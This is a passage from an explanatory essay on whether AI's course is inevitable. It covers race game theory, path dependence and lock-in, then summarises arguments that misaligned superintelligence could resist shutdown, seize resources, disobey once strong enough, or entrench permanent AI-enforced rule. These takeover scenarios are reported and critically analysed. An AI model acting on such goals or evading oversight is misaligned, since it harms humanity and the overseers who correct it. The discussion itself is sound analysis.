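The mechanism depends on a competitor staying outside any agreement to refuse the technology, so it is a weaker argument against a rule that covers every capable country and that inspectors can enforce. It also assumes that adopters gain an advantage. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, superintelligence would kill everyone, including whoever built it, so building it would bring no advantage. Competition might still push people to build it, because they can misjudge the danger and nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

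### The Mechanize essay and its critics

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu combine several of these arguments in "The future of AI is already written" (2025). In a passage that Drago quotes, they predict that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever people choose now. They cite simultaneous inventions, as well as the Aztecs and the Spanish, who separately developed irrigation, currency and bureaucracy over more than 10,000 years.

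They then discuss why people have restricted nuclear power but not given up nuclear weapons. Coal and gas can replace a nuclear power station at a similar cost, but no conventional weapon can replace a nuclear bomb. They think AI, like the bomb, has no close substitute, because it could in principle perform any task and would make a country that adopts it much richer. They also expect machines that replace workers to outcompete tools that assist them.

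They have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mechanize develops simulated workplaces and training data meant to make full automation possible. Drago adds that the company needs talented researchers, who are scarce and may be easier to recruit if they think refusing would change nothing.

Drago objects on historical grounds that societies don't always adopt a useful technique they have. People in ancient Mexico built roads and put wheels on small figures, but didn't use carts. Ogburn himself doubted that the wheel was inevitable, because he thought people had probably invented it only once. *No True Scotland*, an essay that collects similar cases from before the modern era, concludes that there are more workable paths than people assume, though it also asks how relevant those cases are now. Such cases are probably less relevant to whether a technique spreads, because news of it can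 now reach the whole world in a day.

Drago also accuses Mechanize of changing its claim. Its essay first says that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and later limits the strongest claim to those that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. If people decide afterwards which technologies had such an advantage, no evidence can count against the theory. But Mechanize has said in advance that AI offers one. If a country turned down capable AI for decades and stayed as rich and secure as its neighbours, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

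Drago argues that people can steer technology, citing solar and wind power, which governments subsidised long before they could compete with coal. He also cites AI itself, since Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret, and wealthy donors backed OpenAI as a non-profit. These decisions probably made modern AI arrive sooner, though others might have taken similar steps a few years later. Drago hopes that similar efforts could produce AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. He warns that the opportunity may pass, because workers who lose their incomes can no longer pay for such tools.

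He also argues, less convincingly, that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable don't need to do anything for it. Someone certain that a railway will be built may still want to build it sooner, or to own it. Mechanize says openly that the only real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to do it.

Other critics accept more of the argument. *Water Above the Ocean* takes a technodeterminist view and treats it as a reason to worry about AI. It argues that a government that no longer needs its citizens' labour may have little reason to treat them well, so they would depend on their rulers' kindness. *Human agency at stake* also accepts that automation is inevitable, but denies that this is what limits human agency.

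### Technology as a human choice

Lovely rejects inevitability more completely. In Obsolete, he quotes Sam Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", and replies that it happens because people with various motives make choices. Altman's remark can't be true as it stands, since supersonic airliners are possible and no airline has flown one since 2003. Lovely also describes effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose manifesto derives the inevitability of human-level AI from the second law of thermodynamics. That law says that the entropy of an isolated system doesn't decrease. It holds whether or not a planet has life or data centres, so we can't use it to predict which machines people will build.

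In the 1980s, Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker gave the most influential academic account of such choices, which they called the social construction of technology. They showed that different groups wanted different things from the early bicycle. Young men liked the high-wheeled version because it was fast and daring, while many women and older men thought it dangerous. Dunlop meant his air-filled tyre to reduce vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until riders using it began to win races. The low bicycle with air tyres became standard only after these groups saw it as a solution to their different problems.

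The history of the bicycle is good evidence that a machine's form isn't settled from the start. But critics came to accept the tyre partly because it was faster, which fits Dafoe's emphasis on competition. The theory has trouble explaining cases like this because it doesn't treat technical feasibility as a separate factor, as van de Poel observes in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society* (2020).

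Whether an outcome seems inevitable also depends on how broadly it is described. Refrigerators can run on gas as well as electricity, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the electric motor in household refrigerators to the power industry's influence. People might easily have ended up with gas refrigerators, but it is harder to imagine rich countries with no refrigerators. Similarly, which companies and designs dominate AI could be accidental even if the arrival of very capable AI is not.

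According to Dafoe, scholars who study particular meetings and decisions tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries tend to find a fixed direction. He compares the second group to someone who correctly notices that the tides follow the moon without knowing why. People who study the wind would be wrong to dismiss that observation. Both groups can be right, since a person may be able to change what happens this year without changing what happens in a century.

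Van de Poel prefers a view between the two, in which technology and society shape each other. Technologies become hard to change partly for social reasons, such as the money and organisations that come to depend on them. On this view, people can steer a technology, but mostly while it is new and they don't yet know its effects. By the time they know the effects, the technology is hard to change. This problem is called the Collingridge dilemma. Van de Poel suggests delaying the point at which a technology becomes entrenched, and treating its introduction as an experiment.

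Fisher and Severini make a different criticism, arguing that belief in inevitability is a philosophy of history. To be certain that AI will transform society, one must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that past patterns will continue, and that progress will stay exponential. The last depends on whether new ideas arrive faster than new obstacles. They cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so keeping the same pace requires doubling the effort in that time. AI might supply that effort cheaply, but nobody can be certain of that in advance.

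Although tests can't show that a trend will last forever, they can settle many questions about what machines can do. GPT-4, for example, proved Pinker's guess about larger language models wrong. It therefore goes too far to say that science can't settle these disagreements.

### A race between two developers

Competition is the part of the argument most relevant to AI in the next few years. A simple game shows when it forces people to race. Two developers, A and B, each choose to go slowly or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

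| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A goes slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or go slowly. If B goes slowly, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by going slowly. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because each developer would gain by racing even if it were certain that the other would go slowly.

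If the lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 2, A does better by going slowly when B goes slowly, since 3 is more than 2. A should still race if B races. Both going slowly and both racing are now stable outcomes. If A thinks B will go slowly with probability p, going slowly gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Going slowly is better for A if p is more than one half.

More developers make restraint harder. Suppose A has ten rivals instead of one, and restraint fails if any of them races. If A thinks each rival is equally likely to go slowly, independently of the others, that likelihood must be above about 93% for the chance that all ten go slowly to exceed one half.

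The game that AI developers are playing depends partly on how long a lead lasts. A company whose rivals can copy its model within months gains less from racing than one that can keep its lead for years. The game also depends on who would suffer if something went wrong. If a rushed system would probably harm its own makers, they gain less from racing while others go slowly, and if it would kill everyone, they would do better to go slowly too. Penalties can also reduce the gain from racing, provided that someone can detect it. Inspections make penalties possible and give each side a reason to trust the other.

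However, developers act on what they believe the payoffs are. If developer A thinks superintelligence would be deadly and developer B thinks it would bring victory, B may race even if A is right. Evidence about the danger could therefore change what developers do, even if the technology stays the same.

Repetition can also make restraint stable, even with the original payoff of 4. Suppose both developers go slowly until one of them races, and after that both race in every round. If d is the chance that there will be another round, going slowly is at least as good as racing when

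3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. A developer who races gains one point now but loses two in every later round. This works for products that companies release year after year. It fails if the first superintelligence gives its owner the decisive advantage that Bostrom describes, because then there is no later round in which to punish the winner.

### How a claim of inevitability can make itself true

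In the game with a payoff of 2, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If A hears often enough that B will race whatever happens, its estimate of p may fall below one half, which makes racing its best choice. B sees A racing and concludes that the prediction was right. Fisher and Severini think that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. With a payoff of 4, predictions about the other developer make no difference, because both would race anyway. But developers who hear talk of a decisive advantage can also come to believe that the lone racer's payoff is 4 when it is really 2.

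Forecasts have influenced technology in this way before. From the 1990s, chip makers used shared roadmaps that assumed Moore's law would continue, and their suppliers planned new equipment to match. Although the forecast helped keep the doubling of transistor counts on schedule, chips still improved as predicted.

Dotson (2015) studies how people's everyday experiences and constraints lead them to think that some technologies are unavoidable. For instance, someone who lives in a town without buses will find it hard to see the car as a choice.

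A belief can be true even if it helped cause the outcome it predicted. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. The people who predicted the failure were right, and a depositor who ignored them would have lost money. A developer that goes slowly while its rival races is in the same position as that depositor, since its payoff is 0.

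An outcome that happens only because people expect it is not strictly inevitable, since different expectations would have prevented it. The present AI race is also weak evidence for inevitability, because belief in inevitability may have helped to start it. Expectations also drive bank runs, and telling depositors to stay calm seldom ends one. The United States largely ended bank runs with federal deposit insurance, which began in 1934 and made it safe for people to leave their money in the bank whatever other depositors did.

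## How early accidents can fix a technology's course

Chance, like self-fulfilling expectations, can leave people with an outcome that none of them would have chosen alone. The simplest model of path dependence uses only an urn and coloured balls.

The Pólya urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After two draws, the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. After n draws, every number of red balls from 1 to n + 1 is equally likely.

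The share of red balls swings widely at first, then settles as the urn fills and each new ball changes the share less. Before the first draw, it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. Once the urn holds 100 balls and 70 of them are red, there is a 97% chance that the final share of red will be between 60% and 80%. Someone who emptied the urn and started again would be just as likely to end up near 10% as near 70%.

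Both colours survive in this urn, but one takes over if the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. Two red balls and one white then give red a chance of 4/5 instead of 2/3. Eventually every new ball will be the same colour, though nobody can know in advance which.

### Arthur's model of adoption

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) applied this idea to buyers who have preferences of their own. His model became famous in a version published in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Buyers of type R prefer A, buyers of type S prefer B, and the next buyer is equally likely to be either type.

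Both technologies have increasing returns, which means that they become more attractive the more people adopt them. Manufacturers may learn from experience, for example, or more shops may stock spare parts. Suppose each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.5 × adopters of A | 7 + 0.5 × adopters of B |
| Type S | 7 + 0.5 × adopters of A | 10 + 0.5 × adopters of B |

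At first, all buyers choose their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one with equal chance. Type S initially prefers B by 3 points, which A can outweigh only with a lead of more than 3/0.5 = 6 adopters. Once A leads by 7, buyers of both types choose it, each purchase widens the lead, and nobody chooses B again. The market locks in to B in the same way if B gets 7 ahead. Leads of 7 in either direction are called absorbing states.

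Lock-in takes 7 × 7 = 49 adoptions on average, assuming that buyers who value both technologies equally stick with the one they originally preferred. If these buyers toss a coin instead, as in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the average is 41. In one market out of 64, the first seven buyers are all of the same type and lock-in takes only seven adoptions. When A leads by x adoptions, its chance of winning is (7 + x)/14, which is 50% at the start, 71% with a lead of 3 and 93% with a lead of 6.

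Stronger returns make lock-in faster. If each adopter adds 1 point instead of 0.5, the market locks in at a lead of 4, which takes 16 adoptions on average. If each adds only 0.25, it locks in at a lead of 13, which takes an average of 169 adoptions.

With constant returns, earlier adopters add nothing to a technology's value, so R buyers always choose A and S buyers always choose B. One technology may be about 100 ahead after 10,000 purchases, but that is only 1% of the market, and the shares approach 50% each. With decreasing returns, each adopter makes a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power can work like this, because engineers use the best dam sites first. If each adopter subtracts 0.5 from a technology's value, even R buyers choose B once A is 7 ahead, so neither technology can lead by more than 7 and the shares again approach 50%. The order in which buyers arrive decides the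 long-run result only with increasing returns. Even then, Arthur noted, both technologies can survive if further adoption eventually stops adding benefits.

In the model, an outcome can become irreversible without having been inevitable. Before the first purchase, A is no more likely to win than B. Once A has a lead of 7, no later buyer has a reason to change the result. A historian who saw only the later period could easily, but wrongly, conclude that A had been bound to win.

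Buyers in Arthur's model can't delay or refuse replacing their old equipment, so they will inevitably adopt some new technology. The model therefore gives a reason to doubt that any particular design is bound to win, but no reason to doubt Mechanize's broad prediction that people will automate nearly all work.

### The typewriter keyboard

Economists have argued over whether real markets behave like this, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as evidence. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer. In the late 1860s, Sholes built a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jamming, and mechanics at the arms maker Remington nearly finished the QWERTY layout in 1873.

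In 1880 the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Newer mechanisms no longer needed the layout, and a rival, the Ideal keyboard, had a row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these newer machines began to offer QWERTY too.

David attributed this to touch typing, which developed on Remington machines from the late 1880s. A typist's training had to match the employer's machine, so every new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and every new machine gave typists more reason to learn the layout. Changing a machine's keys was also cheaper than retraining a typist, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. David concluded that the industry had standardised too early and on the wrong system. As evidence, he cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's keyboard, a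 layout from the 1930s, repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that they had found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They restated their case in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). In the Navy study, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 who practised on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study took the Dvorak group's starting speed from the first test alone and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four, which by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard and, according to a later researcher, ran the experiment himself.

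Liebowitz and Margolis preferred a test from the 1950s for the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the American government. Ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the Dvorak keyboard as they had on QWERTY. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. The groups were as small as the Navy's, but the comparison was much fairer.

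The Navy's figure is therefore not credible, though QWERTY may still be somewhat inferior. The economic historian Douglas Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cited studies putting Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6%. The ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about typing lessons. They argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that the makers did so when touch typing was new.

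An advantage of a few per cent probably isn't worth the cost of retraining an experienced typist. But David thought that cost was what kept people on QWERTY, so the government test fits his explanation of lock-in as well as his critics' defence of the market. A child who has never typed has nothing to unlearn, but still learns QWERTY because nearly every keyboard in the country uses it.

### Three degrees of path dependence

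In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence and illustrated them with the contest between the video cassette formats VHS and Betamax, which VHS won in the 1980s.

| Degree | Meaning | What would make VHS an example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice had lasting effects but did no harm | The two formats were equally good |
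| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | The choice was bad, and people could have avoided it or could still correct it at a worthwhile cost | Most buyers already preferred Betamax but didn't know that others did too |

These cases are hypothetical, because Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won on merit. Unlike early Betamax tapes, VHS tapes could hold a full American football game. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are common but see only the third as a market failure. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) found no empirical evidence that private markets lock in inferior technologies, and added that less is known about other settings.

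Liebowitz and Margolis start their theoretical argument from another version of Arthur's model, in which all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 point for every ten adopters. Technology B starts at 4 and gains 3 points for the same number. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, although B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that B's owner could sell it below cost at first and profit later, so the market need not stay with A.

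That remedy needs an owner who can foresee how good B will become, and railway builders had neither the owner nor the foresight. The English engineer George Stephenson took his gauge (the distance between the rails) of 4 feet 8½ inches from the coal tramways where he had gained his experience. His rivals for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which became the model for many others, had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge. Puffert reports that many engineers today would choose a broader one if starting again, but don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

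However, *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Puffert's book on the subject, which concludes that the builders lacked perfect foresight but understood how a lead could grow, and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred.

Britain's coal wagons may be an example of the third degree. They were small and outdated, and most belonged to the mines. The railways had to haul them at set rates or compensate their owners. According to research Puffert cites, larger wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56%. A railway or mine could gain little by changing alone, and the small wagons lasted until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War. Whether this was an avoidable mistake depends on what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, which nobody has worked out.

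The same difficulty affects every case of the third degree, because none can qualify if every uncorrected mistake must have been too expensive to correct. The second degree matters at least as much for judging whether people can reverse a technology's course, because it describes a choice that people could not have known they would regret and can change only at great cost.

Reactor design may be another such choice. Most nuclear power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. Cowan, in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), argues that this design dominates, despite being considered inferior to other designs, largely because it was adopted early and developed heavily. The US Navy had developed it for submarines, and the American government then hurried it into power stations during the Cold War to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy. The experience engineers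 gained with it made it the sensible choice for the next station.

Cowan's account of how light water got ahead is stronger than the claim that another design would have been better. No other design received as much development, so they can't be compared fairly. Britain built a fleet of gas-cooled reactors, which suffered long delays. But Canada has run its nuclear power stations on heavy-water reactors of its own design for decades, so a determined government could keep an alternative going.

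The evidence from keyboards, railways and reactors supports the claim that early events can decide which standard prevails, and that the cost of switching then keeps it in place. It is much weaker evidence that markets often stay with a far worse technology when a cheap remedy is available.

### Testing lock-in in the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can decide which option is better, so they avoid the disputes about quality that complicate the historical cases. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan had small groups choose repeatedly between two trading platforms, sometimes after the worse one had been given a head start. In sixty runs, participants "never got stuck on the inferior platform", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009). HKUST, Hossain's university in Hong Kong, made the stronger claim in a 2010 summary that the market always goes to the superior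 platform.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, found that this result is fragile. They ran the experiment with 108 students in Norway, in markets of four, with two people of each type, such as buyers and sellers. Everyone had to use the same platform for five rounds, then could choose for the next ten. With the original payoffs, most groups soon moved to the better platform, and its share stayed above 80% from the eighth round on.

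The researchers then raised only the payoff for being the sole person of your type on the worse platform while both people of the other type are there, like a lone seller with two customers. Nobody can earn that payoff once all four people have settled on one platform, so standard theory predicts that raising it won't matter. But in one version of the game, the better platform's share fell below 30% in the last ten rounds. A head start for the worse platform also made groups less likely to move to a better one.

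Details that look unimportant can decide whether people escape from a bad standard. In both studies, participants could choose again every round without giving up old machines or hard-won skills. Real users have to give these up, which probably makes escape harder for them than for the students.

### Institutions and large systems

Laws and organisations can have increasing returns too. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, likens an organisation's codes and channels for passing on information to long-lasting machinery. Once hundreds of people have learned to use these codes and channels, replacing them is expensive even if a better system exists. People also learn from shared experience what to expect of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them.

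In an influential 2000 article, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that lock-in is likely to be stronger in politics than in markets. A bad law has no direct competitor that people can switch to, as customers can with a bad product. Politicians seldom look far beyond the next election, and voters find it hard to tell which policy caused which result. People who gain power can also use it to change the rules in their favour.

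Pierson's work on pensions shows how much a policy's age can matter. Britain introduced an earnings-related state pension in 1978, and Margaret Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986, when few people had built up large claims. Ronald Reagan had much less success cutting American Social Security, which had paid monthly pensions since 1940. Replacing a system like that with private savings would require one generation of workers to pay twice, once for today's pensioners and once for themselves.

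The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar pattern in large technical systems and called it technological momentum. Society can shape a young system fairly easily. As the system grows, it acquires factories, specialists and investors that depend on it, and it shapes society more. Hughes meant this as a compromise between the social construction of technology, which describes young systems better, and technological determinism, which describes mature ones better.

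His best-known example is the German chemical company BASF, which built huge high-pressure plants to make ammonia before and during the First World War. When demand for explosives collapsed, its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment. They made methanol, and later petrol from coal. By the early 1930s cheap oil had made this petrol uneconomic, and in 1933 IG Farben, which by then included BASF, secured a guaranteed price for it from the Nazi government. The earlier investment gave the company a strong reason to want that agreement, though nothing about the technology required it.

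### Collingridge's dilemma

Momentum makes a technology hard to change by the time people know its effects. This difficulty is half of the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

We can use Arthur's model to calculate the cost of waiting. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 7 and 0.5, as before, and a government wants B to win. It pays each buyer just enough to choose B, until B is 7 buyers ahead and no longer needs the subsidy.

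| A's lead when the government steps in | Average total payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 points |
| 7 | 23 points |
| 20 | 114 points |
| 50 | 647 points |

At the start, the government pays only the R buyers, whose preference for A is slight. Once A is 20 ahead, it must pay both types. R buyers then want 13 points each and S buyers want 7, so a subsidy of 5 points per buyer would change nothing. Arthur warned that small subsidies will not revive a technology that has lost, and that large ones will drive out the winner.

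Five points are worth it only if B is the better technology, which nobody knows at the start. Collingridge therefore advised governments and companies to prefer technologies that are cheap to correct, and to keep alternatives in use, rather than rely on better forecasts. Many small plants with short building times, for example, are cheaper to correct than a few enormous ones. But small plants may cost more to run, and a second technology divides the money for development.

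The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. In 1924, workers making the additive for leaded petrol died of lead poisoning. Medical experts warned at a government conference the next year that exhaust fumes could harm the public, but sales went ahead. Some people knew enough to act early but lacked the power to make others listen.

### Ways out of lock-in

In Arthur's model, buyers keep their purchase forever, but real machines wear out, and every replacement is a chance to switch. A standard can outlive its equipment only because new parts have to match the old ones. A railway that needs new wheels buys them to fit the old track, and later lays new track to fit those wheels.

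Converters weaken this link by making different standards work together. Since 1969, some Spanish trains have crossed into France on wheels that adjust to the narrower gauge. Spain has kept its wider tracks because converting them would cost an estimated $5 billion. A converter can also prolong the old standard by making it less of a nuisance, and it doesn't help when the obstacle is something other than incompatibility. In the 1980s, the Apple IIc computer had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard from QWERTY to Dvorak, but users still had to learn to type on the new layout.

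A much better rival can win without help if its advantage outweighs what the old technology has gained from its users. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in Reason that computers replaced typewriters and Windows replaced the operating system DOS, which counts against any claim that the first successful product can never be displaced. Replacement can be partial, though, as computers kept the typewriter's keyboard.

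Users can also agree to switch together, or a government can make them. In 1886, railway companies across the American South moved one rail about three inches inward along some 11,500 miles of track over two days, so their trains could run on northern lines. They had planned the change for months, and all stood to gain from it. When some owners would lose, as with Britain's coal wagons, agreement is harder, and a change may require a new law or a new owner.

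Lock-in sometimes ends without anyone planning it. Farmers who use predatory insects against pests need their neighbours to do the same, because drifting pesticide kills the insects, so whole districts tend to settle on one method. Puffert cites research showing that new pests or growing resistance to a pesticide have sometimes disrupted these local lock-ins.

All these ways of escaping lock-in depend on someone being free to offer an alternative and others being free to adopt it. Unlike a keyboard layout or railway gauge, a ruler or an AI system strong enough to prevent both could make lock-in permanent.

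## The case that AI outcomes are extreme and permanent

People who expect AI to bring either catastrophe or paradise argue that very capable AI magnifies the effects of whatever aims it serves. They also argue that an early lead in AI can become lasting control, and that nobody can later undo such control or human extinction.

### From a wrong goal to a permanent loss

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not pursue anything that people value. He adds that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate ones. An AI built to cure malaria and one built to make paperclips would both get further with more computers, energy and money, and both would fail if someone switched them off. A weak system with a slightly wrong goal wastes some electricity, but a superintelligence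 with the same goal could take over the land and power stations that people depend on. With the right goal, it could use the same abilities to cure most diseases.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the goal to be wrong because developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals directly. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Humans kept that taste but invented sweeteners with almost no energy. The comparison shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is weaker evidence that the mismatch in AI will be large, because developers, unlike evolution, can look for it and retrain the model.

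Bostrom argues that even an AI with a limited goal, such as making exactly a million paperclips, might keep using resources to check its count, because it could never be completely certain of it. That follows only if the AI treats the smallest gain in certainty as worth any amount of resources, and designers could try to avoid building an AI that does.

Bostrom explains how a lead could grow by describing an AI's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Once AI does most of this work, every improvement adds to the effort. Suppose that two developers' systems both double in capability every year and that one is six months ahead. The leader's system is then always about 1.4 times as capable as the other, which is too small an advantage to take over the world.

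If growth itself speeds up, the same six-month lead can become decisive. Suppose capability after t years is 10/(10 − t) for the leader and 10/(10.5 − t) for the follower. The leader's system is only 1.05 times as capable at the start, but 1.5 times after nine years and six times five weeks before the end of the tenth year. No real system could follow that curve to the end of the tenth year, when capability would become infinite. When the leader's progress slows, the follower starts to catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage quickly, perhaps by disabling its rivals' computers. Nobody knows whether AI will ever improve like this, because nobody has observed a system that does most of the work of improving itself.

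In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts three permanent outcomes as existential catastrophes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia that nobody can escape. He puts the chance that AI causes one within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other risk he considers. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that humanity could survive but never recover from, so the argument rests mostly on extinction and permanent control.

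Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers would have only one chance to get a superintelligence right. Tests on weaker systems are safe and useful, but they can't show how a system will behave once it is strong enough to get away with disobeying.

### A model with three states

The two-outcome picture depends heavily on permanence, as a simple model with invented numbers shows. The world starts in a middle state between catastrophe and paradise. Each year it remains there, it has a 1% chance of moving to catastrophe and a 2% chance of moving to paradise. If both extremes are absorbing states, which the world never leaves, the chance that it is still in the middle gradually falls toward zero. The chance of catastrophe approaches one third, and the chance of paradise approaches two thirds. After 50 years, there is still a 22% chance (0.97 to the power of 50) that the world is in the middle.

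The long-run odds change a great deal if the world can leave the extremes and return to the middle:

| Yearly chance of leaving an extreme | Middle | Good | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, for either | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.1% for both | 3.2% | 64.5% | 32.3% |
| 5% for both | 62.5% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 5% for the good state, none for catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the world has a 5% chance of leaving an extreme each year, the extreme lasts 20 years on average and the world spends most of its time in the middle. If the chance is 0.1%, the extreme lasts a thousand years on average, and the result is close to what full permanence would produce. If only catastrophe is permanent, the world eventually ends up there, and periods in a good state only delay it. With these numbers, that takes 140 years on average.

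Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a similar argument in words in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. They also understand why people who fear catastrophe might want to make some good things permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

The model assumes that the chance of leaving the middle is fixed, which is open to doubt. If both extremes are permanent but the 3% chance shrinks by a twentieth every year, perhaps because people get better at handling AI, the world has about a 55% chance of staying in the middle forever. The model therefore doesn't prove that the middle must empty, because that conclusion depends on assuming both that the extremes last and that the danger, or the opportunity, doesn't fade.

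### How a government could last for ever

Finnveden and colleagues argue that rulers with artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make their values permanent, though they don't argue that this is likely. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Under Riedel's earlier definition, which *What is lock-in?* reports, the world would need a single top decision-maker whose values never change.

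Rulers today can leave a constitution, but they can't make later judges interpret it as they would have. With AGI, rulers could store a mind that knows their wishes in detail and consult it about each new case. Digital copies also protect the stored mind from damage. If three copies each have an independent 1% chance of an error, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five copies about once in 100,000.

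Copying protects data, but an AI's goals might still change as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that this can be prevented. They suggest that a government could restart the AI's original version to judge important cases and watch the versions that have learned more. A government that feared change enough could forbid new philosophy, or even new technology, to prevent unfamiliar cases. They are most confident about a society that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate.

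The rulers would also have to prevent revolts. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme method, in which every person is assigned a loyal AI that watches them all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's economic output. But they report that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A decade later, the scheme would therefore cost between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion a year, so it could become possible, though still expensive, fairly quickly. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

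One reason to doubt that an AI outcome would be permanent is that regimes decay. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the usual causes of decay could disappear. A world government has no foreign enemies, AI systems don't age, and a ruler with machine soldiers doesn't depend on the loyalty of human ones. Old age may matter less than one would expect, though, because they mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years.

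The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He prefers that phrase to "lock-in" because rulers might always be able to change society but never want to. People who can choose their own future preferences might make their loyalty to a party or a religion unshakeable. A government that designs its citizens, most of whom might be digital, could make them sincerely like it and would then not need to spy on them.

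MacAskill also argues that rulers need not have all these powers at the start. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, then use those twenty to prepare for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power also falls from one period to the next. A government with a 10% chance of losing power in every period will eventually lose it, although it has a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

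Some effects of a regime outlast it. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill notes that the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Popes lost the power to order crusades long ago, but Catharism hasn't returned.

This whole argument is about technology that doesn't exist yet. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history, and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues have since filled in many of the details, but they still have to assume that people will learn to give AI systems the goals they intend. If people don't learn this, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge,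 which is the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

### Losing influence without a takeover

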